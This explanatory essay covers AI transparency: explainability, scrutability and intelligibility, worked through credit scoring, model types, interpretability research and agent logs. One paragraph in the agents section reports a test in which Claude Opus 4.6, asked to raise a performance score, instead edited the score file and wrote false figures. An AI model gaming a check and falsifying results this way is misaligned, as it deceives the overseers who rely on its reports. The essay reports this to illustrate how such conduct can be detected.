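# Explaining, scrutinising and understanding AI systems: how much transparency policy can require

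## What it means to explain, scrutinise and understand an AI system

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which information about an AI system is available to a given person and usable by that person. It is the most common demand in AI ethics, according to a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines cited in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020). Laws on credit, data protection and AI make related demands using different terms, such as that systems be explainable, interpretable, intelligible or open to audit. These terms cover at least three separate things a person might want, and a system can supply one without the others.

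Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications and turns one down. The applicant wants to know what counted against her, and perhaps what she could do about it. The financial regulator wants access to the software so that its staff can run test cases and check, for example, whether it marks down one group of people more than another. The loan officer, who works with the scores every day, wants to understand the system well enough to know how a slightly higher income would change a score and when a score looks wrong. A letter giving the applicant reasons would not help the regulator, and the regulator's test results would not help the loan officer much in daily work.

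The software contains a model, a mathematical function that takes in facts about the applicant and produces a score. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how much each fact counts. Training is the automatic process of adjusting those numbers until the model's outputs fit a large stock of past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. The company that built the system is its provider, the bank that uses it is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, distinguishes six roles, including examiners such as auditors and ombudsmen, and the people whose past records were used in training. It attributes much of the confusion over terms to these audiences having different purposes in asking "why?".

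### Reasons, access and grasp

Explicability, or explainability, is the capacity of a system, or of the people who run it, to give reasons for an output. It mainly serves the applicant. Some ethicists use the word more broadly, for a principle that includes accountability. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI also used it broadly in its 2019 guidelines, where, according to *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), "explicability" covered a system's capabilities and purpose as well as its decisions.

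A system is scrutable if someone with suitable access can inspect, test and challenge it. Regulators, auditors and courts need this. Black-box access lets an examiner see only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also shows the model's internals. Black-box access still allows useful tests. If a system scores applications, for example, an examiner can submit the same application twice with one detail changed and compare the scores.

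Intelligibility is the degree to which a given person can grasp how a system works and predict how its output would change. The loan officer needs it, and so do the engineers who maintain the system. The definition draws on *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018). Weld and Bansal considered a stricter test, whether a person can work out the model's output for a given input, but preferred a "what-if" test of whether the person can say what a change to the input would do. Anyone who passes the stricter test also passes the what-if test, but the reverse isn't true. Their example is a program that judges whether text is positive or negative by adding up a number for each word. With thousands of words in its vocabulary, the sums are tedious, but a reader can look up one word's number and immediately see what deleting that word would do.

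Whether a system is intelligible depends on who is trying to understand it. A model's engineers can understand it even when the loan officer using it does not, so a rule that requires an "intelligible" system is incomplete unless it specifies who must be able to understand it.

### Three systems, three different gaps

A simple scorecard that a lender keeps secret is easy to understand but closed to scrutiny. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a hypothetical scorecard that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor devised in 1980. It has eight entries, including whether the applicant owns or rents, whether they have a home telephone, and what kind of work they do. Each answer earns a fixed number of points, and the total determines the lender's decision. Any clerk can add up the points by hand and say exactly how many a different answer would have earned.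 But if the lender keeps the scorecard secret, the clerk's understanding doesn't help the regulator or the applicant.

Suppose a developer publishes all the code, parameters and training data for a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations. Such models have many millions of parameters (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023, *Bridging the Transparency Gap*). An outside expert could run the network as often as she likes, measure its error rate for each group of applicants, and even change a parameter to see what happens. This scrutiny can catch a great deal, but she can't tell why one application scored badly by reading the parameters. As Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, transparency may mean only that the information is available as it stands. Turning it into something a person can follow takes further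 work.

American credit law has long produced the remaining combination, a closed system that gives reasons. The applicant gets an explanation, although nobody outside the lender has inspected or understood the system. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation that implements it, a lender who refuses credit must state the specific, principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. A sample form lists 24 reasons, such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. She may therefore learn that "length of residence" mattered without learning whether a longer stay would have raised her score, or by how much. Selbst and Barocas use Taylor's eight-entry scorecard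 to show that an applicant who falls one point short could truthfully be given all eight factors as principal reasons, because a better mark on any of them would have changed the result. Nobody can tell from a single letter whether the lender refuses one group more often than another.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

In an influential 2016 article, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, or lack of transparency: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model itself. A rule that addresses one source may leave the others in place.

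Building on Burrell's scheme, Selbst and Barocas distinguish two degrees of secrecy. People may know that a score exists but not how it works, or they may not know that it exists. Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, has recently faced complaints about both. In March 2026 it announced a new score that uses twelve criteria instead of about a hundred, and said that consumers would be able to follow the calculation. Six months later, journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that the agency was also running other models, including a separate score for mortgages, as Hesse reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026). Schufa rejected the charge that it was less transparent than it claimed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

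Some of firms' reasons for not disclosing how their AI systems work are legitimate. A scoring method may be a valuable trade secret, and applicants who know the rules may game them. Neither reason is specific to AI, since a bank manager who uses a private rule of thumb could give both.

Disclosure removes secrecy, but readers may still not understand what is disclosed. Source code is unintelligible to people who can't program, and even programmers may learn little from it. The usual remedy is to have experts interpret the system for the public, which is one reason scrutability tends to serve regulators and auditors more directly than it serves applicants.

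Complexity is the source of opacity that neither disclosure nor expertise removes. Selbst and Barocas identify four mathematical properties that make a model easier to follow. The first is linearity, which means that each extra unit of input changes the output by the same amount. The second is monotonicity, which means that increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction. The third is continuity, which means that the output has no sudden jumps. The fourth is having few variables, because people can picture a relationship in at most three dimensions. Large neural networks tend to lack all of these properties except perhaps continuity.

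A system can also be opaque for several reasons at once. Blasek (2025), in conference slides on Schufa, counts more than 250 criteria behind the agency's six older scores for different industries. If Schufa had simply published them all, the criteria would no longer have been secret, but its customers would still have found them hard to understand.

### Rules too complex to read, and rules that make no sense

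A person can get past all three obstacles and still be baffled. Selbst and Barocas's main contribution is to separate "inscrutable" models from "nonintuitive" ones. An inscrutable model has rules so numerous and entangled that nobody can hold them in mind. A nonintuitive model may have rules that anyone can read, but they rest on statistical patterns that nobody can sensibly explain. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. That rule is short and clear, but nobody knows why it should work.

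They use "inscrutable" for a system whose rules people cannot understand, which is not the opposite of "scrutable" as defined above. The published neural network is inscrutable in their sense, even though an examiner can inspect and test it.

Taylor also described a real scorecard of the period that awarded points for length of residence. An applicant who had lived at an address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had been there between six months and one year five months got 30, and those between a year and a half and three years five months got 27. Applicants did not get 39 again until they had lived there for seven and a half years. A clerk could look up the right row in seconds, but the table doesn't explain why someone who moved in last month should be a better risk than someone who has been there for five years. The pattern may have been real in the lender's data or an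 accident of a small sample, and a reader can't tell which from the table. Selbst and Barocas use the example mainly to show how hard such a system is to summarise for an applicant, but it equally supports their other point, that a rule can be easy to read and still hard to make sense of.

The new Schufa score has drawn similar complaints. SCHUFA's website calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks, but the German consumer federation, vzbv (2026), has collected reports from people who find their results senseless. One had more than 300,000 euros, no debts, and a score of 695. Another's rating dropped to "good" although he could identify no change in his circumstances. These cases show that publishing the twelve criteria doesn't explain why those criteria were chosen or why they have the weights they do. They can't show how widespread the feeling is, because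 people who complain to advice centres are not a fair sample of everyone with a score.

An account of a model's rules addresses its complexity, but Selbst and Barocas argue that to judge whether the rules are reasonable, people need to know how the model was developed, including the options its developers considered and dropped. They are sceptical of the popular short cut of requiring models to rely on causes rather than mere correlations. Causes of human behaviour can be as tangled and surprising as anything in a data set, so a causal model might be sounder but no easier to make sense of.

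### What an explanation covers

Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output ("two missed payments last spring lowered your score"), and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole ("missed payments weigh most, then income, then length of employment"). Applicants mostly want local explanations, while regulators and loan officers need something closer to a global one. Selbst and Barocas make a related distinction between explanations that list the facts behind an outcome, like the American refusal letters, and explanations that describe the logic that turns facts into outcomes.

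Explanations also differ in where they come from. An inherently interpretable model, such as the eight-entry scorecard, is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, so it serves as its own explanation. A post hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes a common technique, which is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the complicated one and take the explanation from the simpler model. Weld and Bansal observe that such an explanation necessarily differs from the way the original system operates. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

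It is better to distinguish "local" from "post hoc", although Beaudouin and colleagues treat them as synonyms, as many people do in conversation. A small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) that mimics an entire neural network is post hoc but global. A clerk who reads one applicant's points off the scorecard gives a local explanation that is not post hoc.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have said yes if their monthly income had been 200 euros higher. This can be true and useful without telling the applicant any of the system's rules. Gyevnar and colleagues treat justifications as a separate category. A self-driving car's software might report that stopping for a pedestrian was lawful and safe, which is a good reason for stopping but doesn't explain how the camera image led the car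 to brake.

How much detail an explanation needs depends on who it is for. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly automated car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know quickly that the car has not recognised the cyclist. The engineers who examine the crash need a full record of what each component did.

### The quarrel over words

This vocabulary is not settled. Beaudouin and colleagues found that data scientists tend to use "interpretability", while policy documents tend to use "explainability". Their paper treats the two as synonyms because English dictionaries give "explain" and "interpret" nearly the same meaning. A select committee of the British House of Lords heard similarly inconsistent terminology from its expert witnesses and chose "intelligibility" for the whole subject.

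Other writers distinguish explainability from interpretability, but in different ways. Nannini and colleagues define explainability as the ability to communicate how a system works and interpretability as a human's ability to understand it. Gyevnar and colleagues call a simple formula for forecasting a country's population interpretable because a reasonably skilled reader can see how the data lead to the forecast, but they would call it explainable only once a further tool had put it into terms a layperson can use. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, treat the terms as names for competing approaches, recommending interpretable AI where it suits the task and dismissing explainable AI as "fool's gold". Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems.

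Writers also disagree about whether explainability is part of transparency or the reverse. Beaudouin and colleagues take the first view, and report that Waltl and Vogl took the second in 2018. Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for the model and "transparency" for the people and procedures around it, covering who designed the model, how they tested it and who governs it. Beaudouin and colleagues say such differences matter only as signs that there is no consensus. That may be right for scholars, but it looks too relaxed for legislators, because under Mittelstadt's usage a bank could meet a duty of "transparency" with extensive documentation of testing and oversight, without ever giving a refused applicant a reason.

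Some of the disagreement arises because people want transparency for different reasons. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, lawyers value it as a means to other ends, such as accountability. Researchers in explainable AI have tended to treat it as an end in itself, a property of the algorithm that better engineering can provide.

In *What is Interpretability?*, the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) raise a more basic objection, that complexity does not make a neural network any less explainable. On one classic account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. Replacing one of the laws with a dozen smaller ones that together imply it makes the deduction longer but leaves it valid. By that standard, a network's output already has an explanation, and complexity only makes it harder for people to understand. This reasoning is hard to fault, but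 an applicant given several million multiplications as an explanation would still feel cheated, which is a strong reason to keep explicability and intelligibility as separate requirements.

In AI planning, the branch of the field in which software works out sequences of actions for robots and other agents, "explicable" has a different meaning. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as how close a plan comes to what an observer expects, given a known goal. In the paper's example, a robot crossing a grid with one arm sticking out takes a detour because the arm might hit a wall on the straight path. A bystander who knows nothing about the arm finds the detour inexplicable. The term applies even though nobody has asked for reasons or given any. In the same literature, a "predictable" plan leaves little doubt about the robot's next steps, and a "legible" or "transparent"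 one leaves little doubt about its goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still reserves "legibility" for the reduction of doubt about goals.

From here on, "transparency" covers explicability, scrutability and intelligibility, as defined above. "Explainability" means the same as explicability. "Interpretable" appears only in the phrase "inherently interpretable model", and models that Selbst and Barocas would call inscrutable are described as too complex to follow. "Black box" refers to an examiner's access rather than the model itself, so a neural network with published parameters can undergo white-box examination even if nobody understands how it works.

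## How transparent each type of AI model can be

How transparent a system can be depends first on the type of model it uses. A lender could score loan applications with a one-page list of rules, a neural network, or software that reads an applicant's documents and acts on them unsupervised. These systems differ in how many steps they take from input to output and in whether a person can understand each step.

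### Rule lists and points scorecards

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a computer or a clerk checks in order, stopping at the first one that applies. A lender might refuse anyone with a bankruptcy in the past three years, then refuse anyone with both three or more missed payments and debts above half their annual income, and accept everyone else. The rule that applied is the reason for the decision, so the lender needs no separate method to find one. An examiner can spot an unlawful or silly rule by reading the list. A loan officer can work out the effect of any change in an applicant's circumstances by going down the list again.

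A points scorecard, like the eight-entry one Winnie Taylor devised, uses addition instead. Its explanations are a little less tidy because no single answer decides the result, but all the arithmetic is visible.

A long rule list can be hard to understand. In a list of 400 rules, the last rule applies only if the other 399 did not, so fully explaining a decision made by that rule means listing 399 conditions that the applicant didn't meet. Adding a rule near the top can also change the outcome for people who used to reach rule 250. An examiner can still read each rule and run test cases, but nobody can say what the list as a whole does. Length is less of a problem for scorecards. A scorecard with 250 rows is tedious to read, but adding a row doesn't change how many points the others are worth.

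### Linear and logistic models

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Lenders usually want a probability, which has to lie between 0 and 1, so they use a logistic model. In this model, the weighted sum gives the log-odds of default. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

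Suppose the model has two inputs, the number of missed payments and the debt ratio (debts divided by annual income):

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.8 × missed payments + 2 × debt ratio

An applicant with three missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.6 has log-odds of −3 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 0.6, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%. Anyone can see that missed payments contribute 2.4 to the log-odds and debt contributes 1.2. Counterfactual explanations are just as easy to get. Her risk would have been 45% with two missed payments instead of three, or 50% with a debt ratio of 0.3 instead of 0.6.

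Even so, the lender must choose how to explain the result, because the contributions are in log-odds, which few applicants understand and which don't convert into a fixed number of percentage points. At this applicant's debt ratio, the first missed payment raises the risk from 14% to 27%, while the sixth raises it from 90% to 95%.

The contributions also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The figures of 2.4 and 1.2 compare her with someone who has no missed payments and no debt. If the lender compared her with a typical customer who had two missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.1, the contributions would be 0.8 and 1.0, and debt would become the main reason for the refusal. American law requires lenders to state the principal reasons, and here the order of those reasons depends on the choice of comparison, which isn't part of the model.

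An examiner who has the weights can calculate the result for any applicant. She still needs data on real applicants to check whether the model marks down one group more than another, because a harmless-looking input such as a postcode may stand in for ethnicity. The weights can also mislead her about borrowers. When two inputs tend to rise and fall together, training can divide their joint effect between them almost arbitrarily, and may even give one of them a weight with the wrong sign.

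### Small decision trees and additive models

The questions in a decision tree lead each applicant to an end point, or leaf, which holds a risk estimate. The applicant's path to that leaf explains the estimate. Training builds the tree by trying many possible questions, keeping the one that best separates past defaulters from the rest, and repeating the process within each branch. A tree can also represent patterns that a plain weighted sum can't, such as debt mattering only for people who have missed payments. But its estimates can jump suddenly, since debt ratios of 0.499 and 0.501 may lead to different leaves.

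Each extra level of questions in a decision tree can double the number of leaves. A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, which fit on an index card, while one with twenty levels can have more than a million. The larger tree is not intelligible, since no loan officer could grasp it as a whole. It is still explicable, because an applicant's path through it is only twenty answers long, so the lender can give reasons for every refusal.

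A generalised additive model keeps the addition of a logistic model but replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds of default = constant + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(debt ratio) + …

Training fits the curves to past cases. The first missed payment might add a lot of risk and the fifth hardly any. The model still adds the contributions together, so the lender can read off each one, but the loan officer now needs a chart for each input instead of a single number. The scorecard that Taylor described, with its odd dip in the points for length of residence, is effectively a model of this kind with a stepped curve. A chart would make the dip obvious to an examiner, who could then ask the lender to justify it. Developers can add a few pairs of inputs that act together and draw each pair as a heat map, but they have no good way to draw the combined effect of three or more inputs.

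All of these models are inherently interpretable if they are small enough. For some applications, they may be as accurate as less interpretable models, according to *Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Researchers disagree about how often this is true.

### Tree ensembles and the Shapley value

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different random sample of past cases, and the ensemble averages their predictions. In gradient boosting, each new tree trains on the earlier trees' errors, and the ensemble adds the predictions together. Anyone can read a single tree, but with 500 trees of six levels each, an applicant's score depends on the answers to 3,000 questions, and many of the trees move the score in opposite directions.

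Scrutiny suffers much less than understanding does. The calculation is exact and repeatable, so an examiner can rerun any case and try thousands of variations on it. Reasons, however, now have to come from a post hoc method. A popular one is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. Here the inputs are the contributors and the prediction is what they divide. Let n be the number of inputs and v(S) the model's prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. The share of input i is then

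φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when i becomes known in addition to S. The left-hand bracket is a weight. The formula amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how far the prediction moves when i's turn comes.

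Suppose an ensemble predicts a 10% risk of default with neither factor known, 30% with missed payments alone, 20% with debt alone, and 60% with both. With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each gets a weight of one half:

- Missed payments: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30 points
- Debt: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20 points

The shares add up to 50 points, the gap between 10% and 60%. They always add up to the full gap. This is much of the method's appeal, because the lender gets a list that looks just like the contributions from a logistic model.

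The resemblance is misleading because the shares hide the interaction between the two factors. Missed payments alone add 20 points and debt alone adds 10. The other 20 points (60 − 30 − 20 + 10) arise only when both are present, and the formula gives half of them to each factor. A different ensemble that predicted 10%, 40%, 30% and 60% in the same four situations would have no interaction but would produce the same shares of 30 and 20. A loan officer who had only the shares couldn't tell the two ensembles apart, although debt alone gives a risk of 20% in one and 30% in the other.

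Software can report interactions separately, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs of inputs, plus larger combinations. It also has more than a million sets S, so programs use shortcuts or samples. Someone also has to decide what it means for an input to be unknown. The usual approach is to fill the gap with values from other people's records and average the predictions, so the shares depend on whose records the lender uses.

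### Deep neural networks

An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. A logistic model is in effect a single neuron. A deep neural network has thousands or millions of neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A first-layer weight on missed payments affects the score only through all the later layers, and the size of its effect depends on every other input, so nobody can tell from the weight how much missed payments contributed to the score.

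Models that process photographs or sound are even harder to explain, because their inputs are pixels or tiny slices of a recording, which mean nothing individually. A perfect list of each pixel's contribution to the score for "cyclist" could show that the score depended on the lower left of the image, but not what the network had detected there.

Black-box tests work as well on a neural network as on a scorecard. White-box access also lets researchers study the network's neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network responded to edges and the deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. In the next two years, other researchers inspected text networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. This work grew into mechanistic interpretability,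 a field that tries to describe the mechanisms inside a network. Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, people's understanding of how they work may fall further behind what they can do.

### Large language models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its other layers process the information at each position.

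A language model is harder to test than any of the types above because its range of possible inputs is so large. A scorecard with eight entries and five possible answers per entry has 390,625 combinations of answers, and a computer could check them all in seconds. An examiner can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts someone might type into a language model, and a small change in wording can alter the output.

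A user can ask a language model for its reasons, but the answer is just more generated text. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from plausible invention. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, therefore planted known concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything. In some scenarios they did, and they named the concept correctly. This is evidence of a limited ability to report internal states, but it gives little assurance about the reasons a chatbot offers for a particular answer.

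*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) sets out a method for following a model's internal computation on a single prompt. Most researchers at the time thought individual neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be readable, so the Anthropic team trained a replacement for part of the model, built from units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many match a concept a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature strengthens or weakens the others, draw the result as a graph, and remove the weak links. They then suppress or activate features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

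*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly gave Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model produced "Sacramento". The graph therefore explained the output, and the experiment supported that explanation. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route. Nearly every prompt the team studied involved several mechanisms working in parallel, so a single reason would usually leave something out.

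The method covers only part of what such a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They chose those prompts themselves, and customers may type nothing like them. In tests on a smaller model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original half of the time. The method also takes attention as given, so it can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues report that a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links even after pruning. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their method found no problem, that would be only weak evidence that there was none. This is the most important limitation for anyone hoping to certify a model as safe.

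An explanation of how a model handles one prompt may also not apply to the next. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied circuits, the small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. They found evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task, and that standard methods for finding circuits can merge several mechanisms into one circuit that scores about as well as the separate ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components stay much the same across examples of a task, but disabling one harms an unrelated task about as much as the original one. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

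### Whether a single neuron has one meaning

If individual neurons were understandable, researchers could study the model directly instead of using an imperfect replacement. That seemed hopeless in 2023. Nick Cammarata, who started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically, recalls that only about 1.7% of them were understandable even by the project's most lenient measure.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argued that the field had given up too early. Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this account, much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that start with a core meaning and add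 related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports more systematic tests on a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The team then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and checked whether another model could simulate the neuron from the description alone. The simulations recovered 73% of the performance that could be recovered after removing the neuron. That is impressive, but the descriptions still miss about a quarter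 of what the neurons contribute. The team also found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

Anthropic's research fellows reached a similar conclusion in November by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying that each neuron has one meaning. In the paper's example, a neuron promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so it makes the same contribution for two unrelated reasons.

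Some behaviours seem to depend on surprisingly few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". When they held all but about 200 chosen neurons at their average activity, the model preserved this behaviour almost perfectly.

Subject-verb agreement is a very small part of what a language model does, though, and the number of neurons needed grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a forum post replying to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The post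 comes from a little-known group and doesn't test the 90% figure, but it does show why readable neurons wouldn't by themselves make a readable model. As with the list of 400 rules, 286,000 lines about a single token would not help a refused applicant or a regulator, even if each line clearly described one neuron.

Another approach is to look only for the internal activity that is easiest to put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a technique that links each word in the model's vocabulary to the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. These patterns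 make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. With them removed, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning collapsed. Much of what the model does well therefore doesn't depend on the patterns this technique can read.

Policymakers can't use these results to work out what percentage of a language model researchers now understand. A quarter of prompts, 73% of recoverable performance and a tenth of internal activity are shares of different things, and none is a share of the model's behaviour.

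### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal by taking one action after another. The model reads its instructions, writes out reasoning, and calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. It then reads the result and continues. A lender's agent might fetch an applicant's credit record, read her payslips, run the scorecard and draft the decision letter. Each result feeds into the next step, so a payslip misread early may not cause visible trouble until many steps later.

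In one respect, an agent is easier to examine than the model inside it, because many of its intermediate steps leave a readable record. A log lists each action, when it happened and what it returned. If the log shows that the agent never opened the payslips, the lender has found a serious fault without having to examine the model's neurons. The log doesn't explain why the agent took an action. The agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, offers an explanation, but researchers have to test whether it matches the computation that produced the action.

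Much of a model's computation does not appear in the text it writes. Anthropic describes an example from its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score and it instead edited the file containing the score. The model's internal pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false figures. A log would have revealed the edit, but the internal evidence suggests that the edit was not an innocent mistake.

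Logs have practical limits too. A long task can produce thousands of entries, and a reviewer who has another model summarise them is relying on another post hoc explanation. Repeating a run is also harder than rerunning a tree ensemble. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, and web pages and databases change, so the same instructions may lead to different actions later. An examiner can reconstruct what happened only if the deployer kept a full record during the run, including the results from each tool and the version of the model.

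### Open weights, interfaces and products

A provider can restrict scrutiny of any type of model by limiting what it releases. The Royal Society notes that people use "black box" both for proprietary models that users can't access and for models too complex to follow.

The most open of the common forms is an open-wecight release, in which the provider publishes the model's parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then do a white-box examination, as Arora and colleagues did with Llama. With *circuit-tracer*, a free software package, outsiders can draw graphs like Anthropic's for models that already have suitable replacement parts, then change features to see how the output responds. Open weights also allow comparisons between versions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals,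 which helped an auditor find behaviours that had been deliberately trained in. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. However, open weights often come without the training data, so an examiner may be unable to trace a pattern's origin.

A programming interface lets outsiders send inputs to the provider's computers and get outputs back automatically. They can use it to submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ in one detail. They can sometimes also work out a simple model completely. For example, if they know that a lender uses a logistic model with two inputs, and they get exact probabilities back, they can calculate the constant and both weights from three well-chosen queries. No comparable shortcut exists for a large neural network. The provider can also replace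 the model behind the interface, so a result from March may no longer hold in June.

Outsiders who can use only a finished product, such as a chatbot or a bank's website, have even less direct access to the model. The provider's hidden instructions, its filters and its stored data about the user all affect the output, and a tester can't separate their effects from the model's. Usage limits may also prevent large tests.

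The companies that sell closed models also produce the most detailed evidence about how those models work. Outsiders can read Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't repeat the experiments on that model because they don't have its parameters.

### The three properties by model type

For an examiner with full access to the model, and with the rule lists and trees kept small, the types compare as follows.

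| Model type | Explicability: reasons for an output | Scrutability: inspection and testing | Intelligibility: grasp of how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list or points scorecard | The rule that applied, or the points for each answer | An examiner can read every rule and check any case by hand | A clerk can follow all of it |
| Linear or logistic model | An exact contribution from each input, relative to a chosen comparison | An examiner can read every weight, but needs data on applicants to check effects on groups | Staff can predict the direction of any change, and its size with a calculator |
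| Decision tree | The applicant's path through the questions | An examiner can read every branch | A clerk can follow all of it |
| Generalised additive model | An exact contribution from each input, read from a curve | An examiner can check each curve for odd patterns | Staff can follow it one chart at a time |
| Tree ensemble | Post hoc only; Shapley shares conceal interactions | Exact reruns and large tests are easy, but reading the trees reveals little | General tendencies only |
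| Deep neural network | Post hoc only; for images, often a map of influential pixels | Large tests are easy, and specialists can experiment on the internals | Specialists understand some parts |
| Large language model | Fluent reasons that may be untrue; traced mechanisms for some prompts | Tests reach a tiny fraction of possible prompts; experiments on the internals are possible but incomplete | Users learn its habits; specialists understand fragments |
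| Agent | A log of actions, plus written reasoning that may be untrue | Good for past actions if the deployer kept full logs; exact reruns are difficult | A short run is easy to follow; the model behind it is not |

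## The view that people are owed an explanation of each decision

Many lawyers and ethicists hold that anyone affected by an important decision should be given reasons for it, whatever type of model produced it. On this view, a loan applicant who will never see the lender's software, and couldn't understand it if she did, is still entitled to know why she was turned down.

The most practical argument is that reasons expose mistakes. If the lender's letter lists three missed payments and she has missed only two, she can send in her bank statements and ask for a new decision. Without a reason, she doesn't know which of her records to check. Reasons also help people decide what to do next, even when they can't change the outcome, as the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) points out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. Someone whose health insurer turns them down because of an existing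 illness can stop reapplying and look for another insurer, or vote for a different healthcare system.

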